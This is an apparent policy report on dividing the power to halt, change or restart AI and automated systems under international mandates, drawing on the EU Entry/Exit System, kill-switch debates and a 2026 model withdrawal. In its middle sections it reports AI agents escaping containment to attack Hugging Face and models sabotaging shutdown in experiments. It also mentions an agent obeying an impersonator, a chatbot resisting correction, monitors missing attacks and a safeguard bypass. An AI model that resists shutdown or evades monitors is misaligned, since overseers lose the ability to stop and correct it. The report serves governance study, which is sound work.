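# Who may halt or change AI systems run under international mandates: dividing the power between local, national and global bodies

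## What an override is and which systems it concerns

An *override* is a decision by an authorised body to switch off, change or ignore an automated system that runs under an international mandate. An *international mandate* is a treaty or supranational law (a law made above the level of the state, such as an EU regulation) that either requires the system to run or sets limits on how it runs. People may seek an override when a system does harm or gets in their way.

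The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) is a shared database of the fingerprints, faces and travel dates of non-EU visitors to the Schengen area, the European zone without internal border checks. It became fully operational on 10 April 2026. The next morning, queues at Portugal's main airports were so long that the Public Security Police stopped taking fingerprints and photographs from departing passengers in Lisbon, Porto and Faro, so that people would not miss their flights. Arriving passengers still went through the full check, The Portugal News (2026) reported, and the departures check was running again by early afternoon, according to Lisboeta News' *Biometrics suspended at major airports to ease queues* (2026). This ordinary case raises the questions of whether an airport police force should be able to suspend part of a system that much of a continent shares, for how long, and who may overrule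 it.

### Four powers

The word "override" covers four different powers, so a clause that grants "the power to override" without saying which one leaves it unclear what the holder may do.

A *halt* stops all or part of a system, for a set time or until someone decides otherwise. The Portuguese police halted one part, the biometrics, and went on checking passports.

A *one-off departure* sets aside a single output while the system keeps running. During the EES's start-up period, a passport stamp and a database record could conflict. Where the record held no biometric data, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025), which governed the start-up, left national authorities to decide case by case which to rely on. An officer who relied on the stamp overrode the system for that traveller only.

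A *modification* is a lasting change to the system's model, rules, data or limits. A *restart* is the decision to let a halted system run again, with any conditions attached.

The four do not all suit the same body. Suppose the queue at Faro comes from face-matching software that rejects too many genuine travellers. The duty officer can see this happening and turn the matching off for the afternoon. The lasting fix would be to loosen the match threshold, which is how alike two photographs must be for the software to treat them as the same person. But looser matching also lets more impostors through, and an impostor who enters at Faro can be in Berlin the next day. The officer has no figures on that risk and doesn't answer to anyone in Berlin. So the officer is well placed to order the halt, but a body that sees every state's error rates and answers to all the states is better placed to change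 the threshold. EU law followed roughly this pattern when the EES was new. Until early September 2026, border police could pause the biometrics at a crowded crossing point for a few hours. But the original rule obliged every state to start using the EES fully at all its crossing points at once, and relaxing that rule even for 180 days took an act of the European Parliament and the Council.

Restarting gets the least attention of the four. The clearest recent case involved no treaty. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored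 access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block the bypass. The government ordered the halt, and the company made the modification that had to come before the restart. The halt also affected far more people than the order named, as halts tend to do.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume. The EES start-up rules also contained little about when operation may resume. Once the cause of a suspension had passed, the state had to promptly notify the European Commission and the agency that runs the database, but the rules required little else. That is probably enough for a fingerprint scanner, but it seems unlikely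 to be enough for a system that someone halted because nobody understood its behaviour.

### Three kinds of mandate

An international body operates a *centrally run system* itself. The EU agency eu-LISA runs the EES's central database. A board under a US–Canadian commission sets the outflow of Lake Ontario, largely by following a written formula.

In a *common-rule system*, each state must run its own system to a shared specification. The EES is also one of these, because the scanners, lanes and national networks at the border belong to the member states. The start-up regulation treated the central database and the national systems separately. eu-LISA had to tell the Commission and every state if the central database failed, why, and for how long, while a state that suspended operations at one of its own border posts had to give that notice itself. A drafter deciding who may halt the EES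 therefore has to settle the question separately for at least these two parts of the system.

A state runs a *treaty-limited system* for its own purposes, and the treaty fixes only what the system may not do. For advanced AI this is still a proposal, and no such treaty is in force. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes AI agents that would carry out a state's instructions except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. The treaty might forbid attacks on named data networks or infrastructure. The closest existing equivalent is the EU's AI Act of 2024, a supranational law that requires, among other things, that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez complains that such provisions seldom settle who may stop the system, or when.

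Centrally run and common-rule systems, by contrast, have been in use for years, but most are rule-based or narrow. The EES compares fingerprints and faces, subtracts dates, and lists people who seem to have overstayed. The Lake Ontario formula turns water conditions into a flow. Neither makes plans or will try to get around the person switching it off. Perez regards such evasion as the new difficulty with capable AI agents. The precedents are therefore decent evidence about who should hold a power, for how long and with what notice, but poor evidence about whether a halt order will work on a modern AI agent.

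The kind of mandate also affects whether the power to halt a system or the power to change it needs tighter control. In a common-rule system, the main concern is halting, since other states rely on the system running. In a treaty-limited system, it is usually modification. Treaty partners mostly lose nothing, and may be relieved, when a state switches off its own AI agent, but they lose what they bargained for if the state quietly modifies the agent so that the treaty's limits no longer bind it. A clause copied from a border regulation into an AI treaty could therefore easily restrict the wrong power.

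### Levels, and the terms that go with them

A *holder* is a body that has one of the four powers. Holders sit at three *levels*. The local level covers sites, cities, regions and operators. The national level covers a state's government and its agencies. The global level covers treaty bodies and supranational institutions, including the EU's, although the EU is not worldwide.

All three levels have made decisions about pausing or suspending the EES. The Portuguese police managed the short pauses, according to ECO News' *Portugal says no airport border control halt for now* (2026). They are a national force, but count as local here because they acted as the operator of particular border posts. The Portuguese government decided in December 2025 to suspend the whole system at Lisbon airport for three months, when waits had reached seven hours, according to Veríssimo's *Portugal suspends new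 european passport control system to ease pressure at airports* (2025). The Commission refused when airports, airlines and the Port of Dover asked for a suspension across the summer season, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*.

*Spillover* is a cost or benefit that one holder's decision imposes on people outside its territory. If a border post fully suspends the EES, it records nothing, so a traveller who entered through Paris and left through that post would appear to every other state never to have left. The legislators expected such gaps during the start-up. They told national authorities to disregard the automatic list of overstayers, and barred the EU's border agency from using the data for risk analysis because the gaps could mislead it.

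*Subsidiarity* is the principle that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough and the higher level can do better. The EU's legislators invoked it for the EES start-up rules, arguing that no state could manage a common border system alone, given its scale and effects.

*Capture* occurs when a public body comes to serve a firm, government or group with a stake in its decisions. Airlines, above all Ryanair, pressed for Portugal to suspend the EES over the summer, but that is lobbying, not capture. A police force would be captured if it paused the checks because an airline asked, but not if it did so because of queues it had measured, even if the airline welcomed the pause.

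A *safeguard clause* lets a member depart temporarily from a common rule to meet an urgent risk, subject to notice and review. The EES suspension power was an example. A state had to notify the Commission and eu-LISA within six hours of starting a suspension, but the article that granted the power did not expressly allow either of them to end the suspension.

A *fallback* is the procedure or simpler system that takes over during a halt. Border officers kept stamping passports throughout the EES's 180-day start-up, so a paper record existed wherever the digital one did not. Halting a system that has no fallback is a much bigger decision, and people will put it off for longer.

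### Who sees the harm and who pays for the halt

The people nearest a system usually see its failures first. Pasola reports in *Entry/Exit System update* that in April 2026 a flight from Milan to Manchester left without more than 100 of its passengers, who were still in the EES queue. Staff at the gate could tell something was wrong without any analysis from Brussels. The same holds for AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

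But the people nearest see only their own part of it. Between October 2025 and early April 2026 the EES recorded 45 million crossings and identified 600 people as threats to EU security, according to Commission figures in Agence Europe's *Entry Exit System becomes fully operational in Schengen area* (2026). That is one person per 75,000 crossings. At that rate, a six-hour pause that let 10,000 travellers skip the biometrics would let about 0.13 such people past, even if only the biometrics could have caught them. A three-month suspension covering a million travellers would let about thirteen past. These are rough estimates based on invented traffic figures, and they understate the danger of a halt announced in advance, since anyone with a reason to avoid the scanner could choose that airport. Still, they suggest why a local body might reasonably have the power to order a short halt but not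 a long one.

Those running the two ends of the system may disagree about what went wrong. Portugal's interior ministry and the Commission gave different accounts of the queues of May 2026, and each had an interest in its own. The ministry blamed occasional IT failures, building works and heavy traffic bunched into short periods. The Commission denied that the EES was the cause and said that a registration takes just over a minute on average, according to Lusa's *European Commission denies new system causes airport queues* (2026).

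Local holders can also be too slow to halt a system. At a border post, the holder gains from a halt because the queue shrinks, while other states carry the risk. A company running a profitable AI model loses money by stopping it, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it keeps running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, interviewed by Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, thinks a local cut-off switch is technically trivial but doubts that anyone would use it: "The incentives are just not aligned". A rule designed to keep border posts from halting systems too readily could, if applied to AI developers, restrain people who are already too slow to halt them.

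### The order of decisions

A drafter does best to start with the machinery and leave the lawyers' questions for later, because a power to stop something that nobody can physically stop is worth very little. Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm gives some support for this. In about four-fifths of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing piece for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional; for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly technical. (The four-fifths may be too high, since a system that someone stops in good time often produces no incident to report.) Both pieces have to be there, and the decisions come in roughly this order:

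1. Where can the system be stopped, and who has a hand on it at each of those places today?
2. Which level should hold each of the four powers, given what it can see and whom its mistakes would hurt?
3. How many holders must agree? One may be enough to halt, while a restart may need several.
4. How far may each holder depart from the shared rule, and what happens when the permission runs out? The EES suspension power lapsed in September 2026, and EU officials then informally let nine countries go on delaying full checks, as Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported.
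5. Who reviews a halt afterwards, and who settles the matter if one state thinks another's halt was a pretext?

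## Finding where a system can be stopped, and who may stop it now

Before a treaty gives anyone the power to halt an AI system, its drafters need a list of every place where somebody could physically stop the system and who controls each one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the people with technical control "intervention owners" and points out that they may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A clause that lets a ministry halt an AI service does little if the only working control belongs to a cloud company abroad and nobody at the ministry knows how to contact it.

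### Four stopping points

Most networked systems have at least four stopping points, from a single use of the system down to the machines it runs on. The speeds below are rough estimates for an operator that has already decided to act.

| Stopping point | Who has physical control | How fast a stop works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single use (one request, one session, one traveller's record) | The user, the officer at the desk, or whoever runs the software that carries out an AI agent's requests | Seconds | Almost nothing |
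| A deployment (one border post, one company's agents) | The operator of the site or the holder of the account | Minutes | Every harmless use at that site |
| The model or central service | The developer, or the agency that runs the service | Minutes to hours | Every deployment that depends on it, in every country |
| The cloud or computing hardware | The cloud or data-centre company | Seconds to cut the power, possibly days to find the right machines | Other customers' work on the same machines |

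In the EES, border police control the posts they staff and eu-LISA controls the central database, so the inventory is short. It is harder to draw up for an AI agent. The agent's model only produces text, and a separate program carries out the requests in that text, such as to send an email or move a file. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software. Whoever runs it can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes.

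Some companies already sell or use controls of this kind. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the agent's credentials. OpenAI changed its own procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Staff who are unsure therefore halt by default. This rule would be useful in a treaty clause, since people who have to justify a halt first tend to wait. OpenAI says the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but that is the company's judgement after the event. Monitors also miss attacks, and Scribner reports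 that when Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring ten times each, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

Hardware seems the surest place to stop an AI system, though a large system runs across many machines and can't be stopped by switching off just one. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank said they would need hardening against tampering, and countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism.

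A stop at any of these points can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a hardware stop might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and a network stop might block one address or many. An inventory that records only "hardware: cloud provider" therefore omits the fact a drafter most needs, the smallest piece the provider can switch off separately.

The right stopping point also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that customer. An agent that has escaped without its developer noticing is much harder to stop, because nobody knows which control to use. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion at its own end, days before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. The inventory should therefore also include controls at the receiving end. A state whose hospitals are under attack can disconnect them even if it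 controls nothing upstream, although this protects only the hospitals and leaves the agent running.

### Perez's four questions

Knowing where the controls are doesn't settle who should use them. Perez proposes four questions for any stopping arrangement:

- What can be interrupted, how quickly, and with what harm to others? He calls these the *technical affordances*.
- Who may order the stop, and over whose objection? This is *interruption authority*.
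- What evidence is enough to justify it? He calls this the *epistemic trigger*.
- Whose knowledge counts in making or disputing the decision? This is *epistemic standing*.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. There is a marked red button, anyone may press it, the danger is easy to see, and nobody needs training to recognise it. Yet shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

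One good outcome after a campaign doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but the case is a fair warning that a clause granting a power isn't enough. The people who hold the power have to know they hold it, and probably have to practise using it.

### Simple, sequenced, networked and distributed stops

The escalator is what Perez calls a *simple* stop: pressing the button is quick and usually safe. He distinguishes three harder kinds.

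A chemical plant needs a *sequenced* stop, in which trained operators shut it down in a set order. The running process keeps heat and pressure in check, so cutting the power abruptly can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This rule makes good use of what employees notice while limiting who can order a shutdown.

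A railway needs a *networked* stop, in which passengers, drivers and controllers each have part of the authority and part of the knowledge. A passenger may notice a fire first, but halting a train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to pass on and check the alarm.

An AI agent needs a distributed stop, because the developer, the organisation using the agent and the company supplying the computers can each stop only part of it. Tasks that the agent has already handed to other systems may continue after it has been shut down. The agent may also work around the halt.

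Systems under international mandates fall into more than one of these groups. The EES is networked, since a gap in one state's records causes travellers to be wrongly flagged as overstayers in all the others. Lake Ontario's outflow formula is closer to the chemical plant. Water keeps flowing into the lake when the formula is switched off, so an order to halt the formula has to specify what outflow the operators should use instead.

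It is less clear how much a drafter should worry about agents resisting a halt. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over anything a user types. These situations were artificial, though, and models in such experiments often suspect they are being tested. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the misbehaviours it measured. That is much lower than 97%, but it would still be an alarming failure rate for a shutdown mechanism.

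Agents can also obey too readily. In one case an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that several states may lawfully halt will receive orders from people it has never dealt with, so the clause needs to specify how to verify that an order is genuine.

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around, rather than on its training or instructions. That standard seems right, but it is hard to meet. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them.

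### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Dropping the incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

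Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, the four-fifths mentioned in the previous section. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, after a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident was coded as having no stop.

The 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

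| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The device that most people picture when they hear "kill switch" is therefore the rarest of the five.

The 972 failures fall into three groups that matter for drafting. In 340, a stop was available and nobody used it, as on the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. For 506 of these the gap was legal or institutional, because the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had authority to require its use. For the remaining 126 it was technical, because somebody would first have had to build the means to stop the system.

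Those totals combine very different cases. The gap was legal in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. It was legal in 87% of cases where the system was not an agent and in 14% where it was. On these figures, a treaty that covers a database or a scoring tool should mainly specify who may order a halt, while one that covers autonomous agents should first ensure that someone can carry out the order.

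However, the advice on agents rests on very few cases. Only 35 incidents involved an autonomous system that could have had a stop but lacked one. The gap was technical in 30 of them, which included 15 vehicles, eight robots and just six software agents. Perez didn't register this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. The version of the database he used also predates the July attack. He found only two systems in the whole database that resisted a stop. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the Grok chatbot, which kept returning to a political topic unprompted after its operators first tried to correct it.

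The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez reports himself. The database misses quiet successes and over-represents recent and visible harms. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases but on feasibility in only 60%, and there is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez used rules to settle the disagreements, except those involving agents or physical harm, which he decided himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed five, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee that they are right.

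The headline figure of 506 to 126 depends heavily on one coding rule, which probably matters more than any other. The study treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, although it also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand. A reader who thinks the screening problem comes first would move many of those cases into the technical column. The finding that the technical means are missing for most physical harms doesn't depend on this rule.

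### What existing law requires

Perez also checked the law for the missing authority and found binding stopping requirements in seven of forty governance instruments. The result is a little less stark than it looks, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and several others are company policies or technical standards that nobody expected to bind. Without the chatbot laws, the count is seven of twenty-seven.

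Only three of the seven provisions apply to a system in operation: those in the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The other four, two from China and one each from Korea and California, apply to a service or to someone's right to use the system. They close one route by which the public uses the model but may leave it running.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports its use. Each agency head can assume that another will order the shutdown.

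Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, has the most complete rules on who must or may stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Giving the operator a duty and the state a separate power is sensible because it covers both companies that cannot see the danger and those that prefer to ignore it.

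None of the seven is a treaty. The survey covers the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the G7's code of conduct and the OECD's principles, but none of them contains a binding requirement to stop anything. The EU's AI Act is the only law above the national level that does. Whoever writes a halt clause for an international AI agreement can copy from national laws and treaties on other subjects, but not from an earlier AI treaty.

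### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawal

The American withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what happens when a government's legal power and a company's technical controls follow different boundaries. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer of those safeguards and was available only to a few organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure, through a scheme Anthropic ran with the government.

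Three days later, the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against foreign users, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

The government cited the demonstrated bypass of the safeguards and national-security powers. It disclosed no specific security finding, and it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so much of what outsiders know about the order comes from the company that objected to it. The concern is still understandable, because if classifiers were the main difference between the public model and the restricted one, a working bypass could have given anyone who knew it access to something close to Mythos 5.

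Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On Perez's four questions, the two sides agreed that the models could be stopped. They disagreed about who should have the authority, what evidence was enough, and whose judgement of the models' safety should prevail.

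The restart was staged, beginning with Mythos 5, and the government had loosened its restrictions on that model by 26 June. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 30 June, and the model was running worldwide a day later, nineteen days after the order. The condition for the restart was a classifier that blocked the bypass. This was at least specific, since it addressed the flaw the government had cited. But the two sides worked out that condition during the halt, without a rule defining what would be sufficient.

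Treaty drafters can learn the most from why Americans lost access. The order divided users by nationality. Anthropic already restricted Mythos 5 to chosen partners and diverted Fable 5's requests by subject, but it could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it could comply only by halting access for everyone. Americans lost Fable 5 even though the government had stated no objection to their using it.

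International mandates are especially prone to this mismatch, because states hold authority over territory and people, while software is divided by account, server and version. If a holder has authority over only part of a system, and the system can't be divided along that line, the holder has to stop all of it or none of it. The EES avoids the problem because each border post stands in one country and can stop without the others. A model served worldwide from a few data centres has no such natural divisions between countries.

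A drafter can define the halt in units that the operator can already separate, such as all accounts billed in a given country, or require the operator to build the division that the law needs and test it before the system goes into service. Building it may be expensive, and it may also intrude on users. To sort its users by nationality, Anthropic would presumably have had to collect identity documents from all of them, for an order that may never come. Sorting by country is less intrusive, although users can disguise where they are. Either way, the technical division has to match the legal authority before an emergency, because ninety minutes is not long enough to build what is missing.

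### The 2026 argument over government kill switches

The June withdrawal relied on export-control law, which was written for other purposes. After the July attack, politicians in several places proposed a power specifically for halting AI systems. Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month, and on 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to advance work on a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues report that some of the American proposals would require companies to build a way to interrupt their systems, and that some would also let officials order its use. The public was receptive. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

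In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel later backed a similar proposal in the Commons, according to a short Russian-language report, hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026). They wanted the state to have a "last-resort power" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

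The UK government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that Britons would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Parliament could still pass the proposal, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports another objection, that a switch leaves British firms as dependent on foreign technology as before.

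The government's argument is sound for one kind of danger but weak for another. If a model in an American data centre is attacking British targets, or helping someone build a weapon abroad, cutting off British customers achieves almost nothing. But if an agent is misbehaving inside a British water company, the company can disconnect it within minutes, and a legal power to order that would help regardless of what happens in California. The Cabinet Office treated access to the model as the only point at which a system can be stopped.

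Its next steps were slightly at odds with the refusal. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that government must be able to "contain the risks" when agents cause serious harm. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) listed measures including plans for responding to such incidents and possible changes to a cyber-security bill, but no power to halt anything. A Cabinet Office press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warned that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than those governments are set up to handle. That risk is usually a reason to decide in advance who may order a halt.

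A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Smith (2026) describes it in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. Such powers might produce the evidence a halt would depend on, but penalising a company takes far longer to work than switching a system off. Smith objects to how little scrutiny the clause received and argues that regulatory friction already delays British access to new models. She also notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. In the terms of the inventory, British companies control only the places where people use the model, not the model itself.

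Perez would replace the single switch with several duties and powers. Those responsible for each stopping point would have to keep it in working order, a public authority could order emergency cut-offs in cloud and computing infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Because some stops will still fail, he adds backup channels and ways to contain the damage. This fits the inventory much better than a single switch does, but it doesn't remove the British difficulty, because a state can order cut-offs only in infrastructure within its reach.

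ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an older campaign text from when GPT-4 was a leading model, tried to get around that. It called for switches at companies and in governments, and for an international arrangement under which world leaders would warn one another and shut down all systems near a dangerous level of computing power. It also proposed shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill, with penalties for anyone who didn't take part. Switching off everything at once would now disrupt hospitals and companies that rely on these services, so drills at one site or in one country at a time would be easier to defend. But a drill would reveal the sort of thing that Anthropic and the Commerce Department discovered in June, at a time when there was no emergency.

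Until states agree on such an arrangement, the country that hosts the developer has the most power to stop a system, and its decisions affect users in other countries. In June, British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else because of a US government order in which their own government had no part.

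## Choosing the level: local knowledge, cross-border effects and capture

Treaty drafters can give the power to halt an AI system to a local, national or global body, rather than leaving it with whichever country hosts the developer. They have to weigh how soon each body would notice a fault, how much of the harm from a halt would fall on people outside its jurisdiction, and how easily someone with a stake in the system could capture it. EU law has a test for balancing local knowledge against cross-border effects, and economics has a theorem. Neither covers capture, but some of the best evidence on it comes from studies of American banks and Indonesian village roads.

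### The subsidiarity test

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union governs whether the EU may act or must leave a matter to its member states. It comes down to four questions:

1. Is this an area where only the EU may legislate, such as customs duties? If so, the test doesn't apply and the EU may act.
2. Can the member states achieve the aim well enough themselves? Regions and local authorities count here as well as national governments, so the EU can't step in merely because a ministry would fail at something a city could do.
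3. Could the EU achieve the aim better, because of the scale or effects of the action?
4. How much of the matter do those answers cover? The EU may act only "in so far as" they justify it.

Outside its exclusive areas, the EU may act only if the member states cannot do the job adequately (question 2) and the EU can do it better (question 3). If the member states can do it adequately, the EU has to leave it to them, even if it would do it a little better.

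The words "in so far as" are the most useful part for overrides because they let a drafter give different powers to different levels. Under the test, Portugal would keep the power to pause a face-matching scanner at Faro, and the EU would have the power to change the match threshold. The power to order a three-month suspension is harder to assign. Portugal is able to order one, but it would leave gaps in other states' records, which is the kind of cross-border effect that can justify EU action.

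Whoever proposes an EU law has to support the claim that the EU would do better than member states acting alone, with figures where possible. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) gives an example. The Commission proposed common rules for the information services that guide river shipping, and pointed out that more than 75% of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border. The Swedish parliament still objected. A drafter could ask for a similar figure before moving the power to halt an AI system to a higher level, such as the share of the system's users who live outside the lower body's territory.

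The subsidiarity test mainly applies to new laws, but in 2024 the EU's General Court considered it in a dispute over a single decision. A national competition authority had started work on a case and then asked the Commission to take it over. The court held that the Commission had not infringed subsidiarity by taking over the case. This is a reasonable model for a local body that halts a system, finds the fault is bigger than it thought, and wants to refer the matter to a higher body.

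### How national parliaments can object

*Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (EUR-Lex, 2016) allows national parliaments to object to a draft EU law that they think breaches subsidiarity. A parliament has eight weeks from receiving the draft to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining its objection. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, so the 27 member states have 54 votes in total.

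| Votes behind the objections | Which drafts | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter (14 of 54) | Certain drafts on policing and criminal justice | The "yellow card": the body that proposed the draft must review it, then give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it |
| A third (18 of 54) | Other drafts | The same |
| More than half (28 of 54) | Commission proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure | The "orange card": the Commission must justify keeping the proposal, which falls if 55% of the Council's members or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament find that it breaches subsidiarity |

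Even with an orange card, national parliaments can't block a proposal unless the Council or the European Parliament agrees. They have never triggered an orange card. They triggered the yellow card three times in the procedure's first fifteen years, in 2012, 2013 and 2016. The Commission withdrew the first proposal and kept the other two.

The usual level of objection is far lower. In 2024 the Commission received 14 reasoned opinions, six of them from Sweden, and only eight of the 39 parliaments or chambers sent any. The most unpopular proposal, on company taxation, drew six votes, a third of the number needed for a yellow card. Objections tend to fall in years when a new Commission takes office, as in 2024, but the Commission received 84 in 2013. The European Parliament thinks the procedure is too cumbersome and has proposed giving national parliaments twelve weeks to object. The Commission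 opposes lowering the threshold, which would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

A member state can also challenge a law in the Court of Justice after it passes, including on behalf of its parliament. In 2024, the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to bring such a case, against a regulation on asylum and migration.

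Parliaments could use this procedure to contest a law that gave an EU agency the power to halt national systems, but not to contest a particular halt, which might be over when the eight weeks for objections had barely started. Because objections rarely reach the threshold, a drafter who copies the procedure into an AI treaty should expect the first allocation of powers to last.

### Oates's theorem and its missing neighbours

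The economist Wallace Oates published his decentralization theorem in 1972. It applies to a public service that benefits only the people in the area that provides it and costs the same whether a central or local government provides it. Under these conditions, local governments that each choose the best level of the service for their own area will do at least as well as a central government that sets one level for everybody.

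For example, an airport might do best to pause biometric checks when the queue reaches two hours, and a ferry port when it reaches four. If harm at each site is the square of the difference, in hours, between the rule used and the site's best rule, then the harm is 0 when each site sets its own. The best common rule is three hours, which is one hour off at both sites, so the total harm is 1 + 1 = 2. If both sites had the same best rule, a common rule could also bring the harm to 0, which is why the theorem's conclusion is only "at least as well".

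All of this assumes no spillovers and no economies of scale, as *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) sets out. Suppose the risk to other countries makes five hours the right rule at both sites. The airport and the port still choose two and four hours, because neither bears that risk, and the harm is 9 + 1 = 10. A common rule of five hours would reduce it to 0. Economies of scale also count against local provision, because testing a large AI model takes scarce experts and it would be wasteful for thirty countries to repeat the same test.

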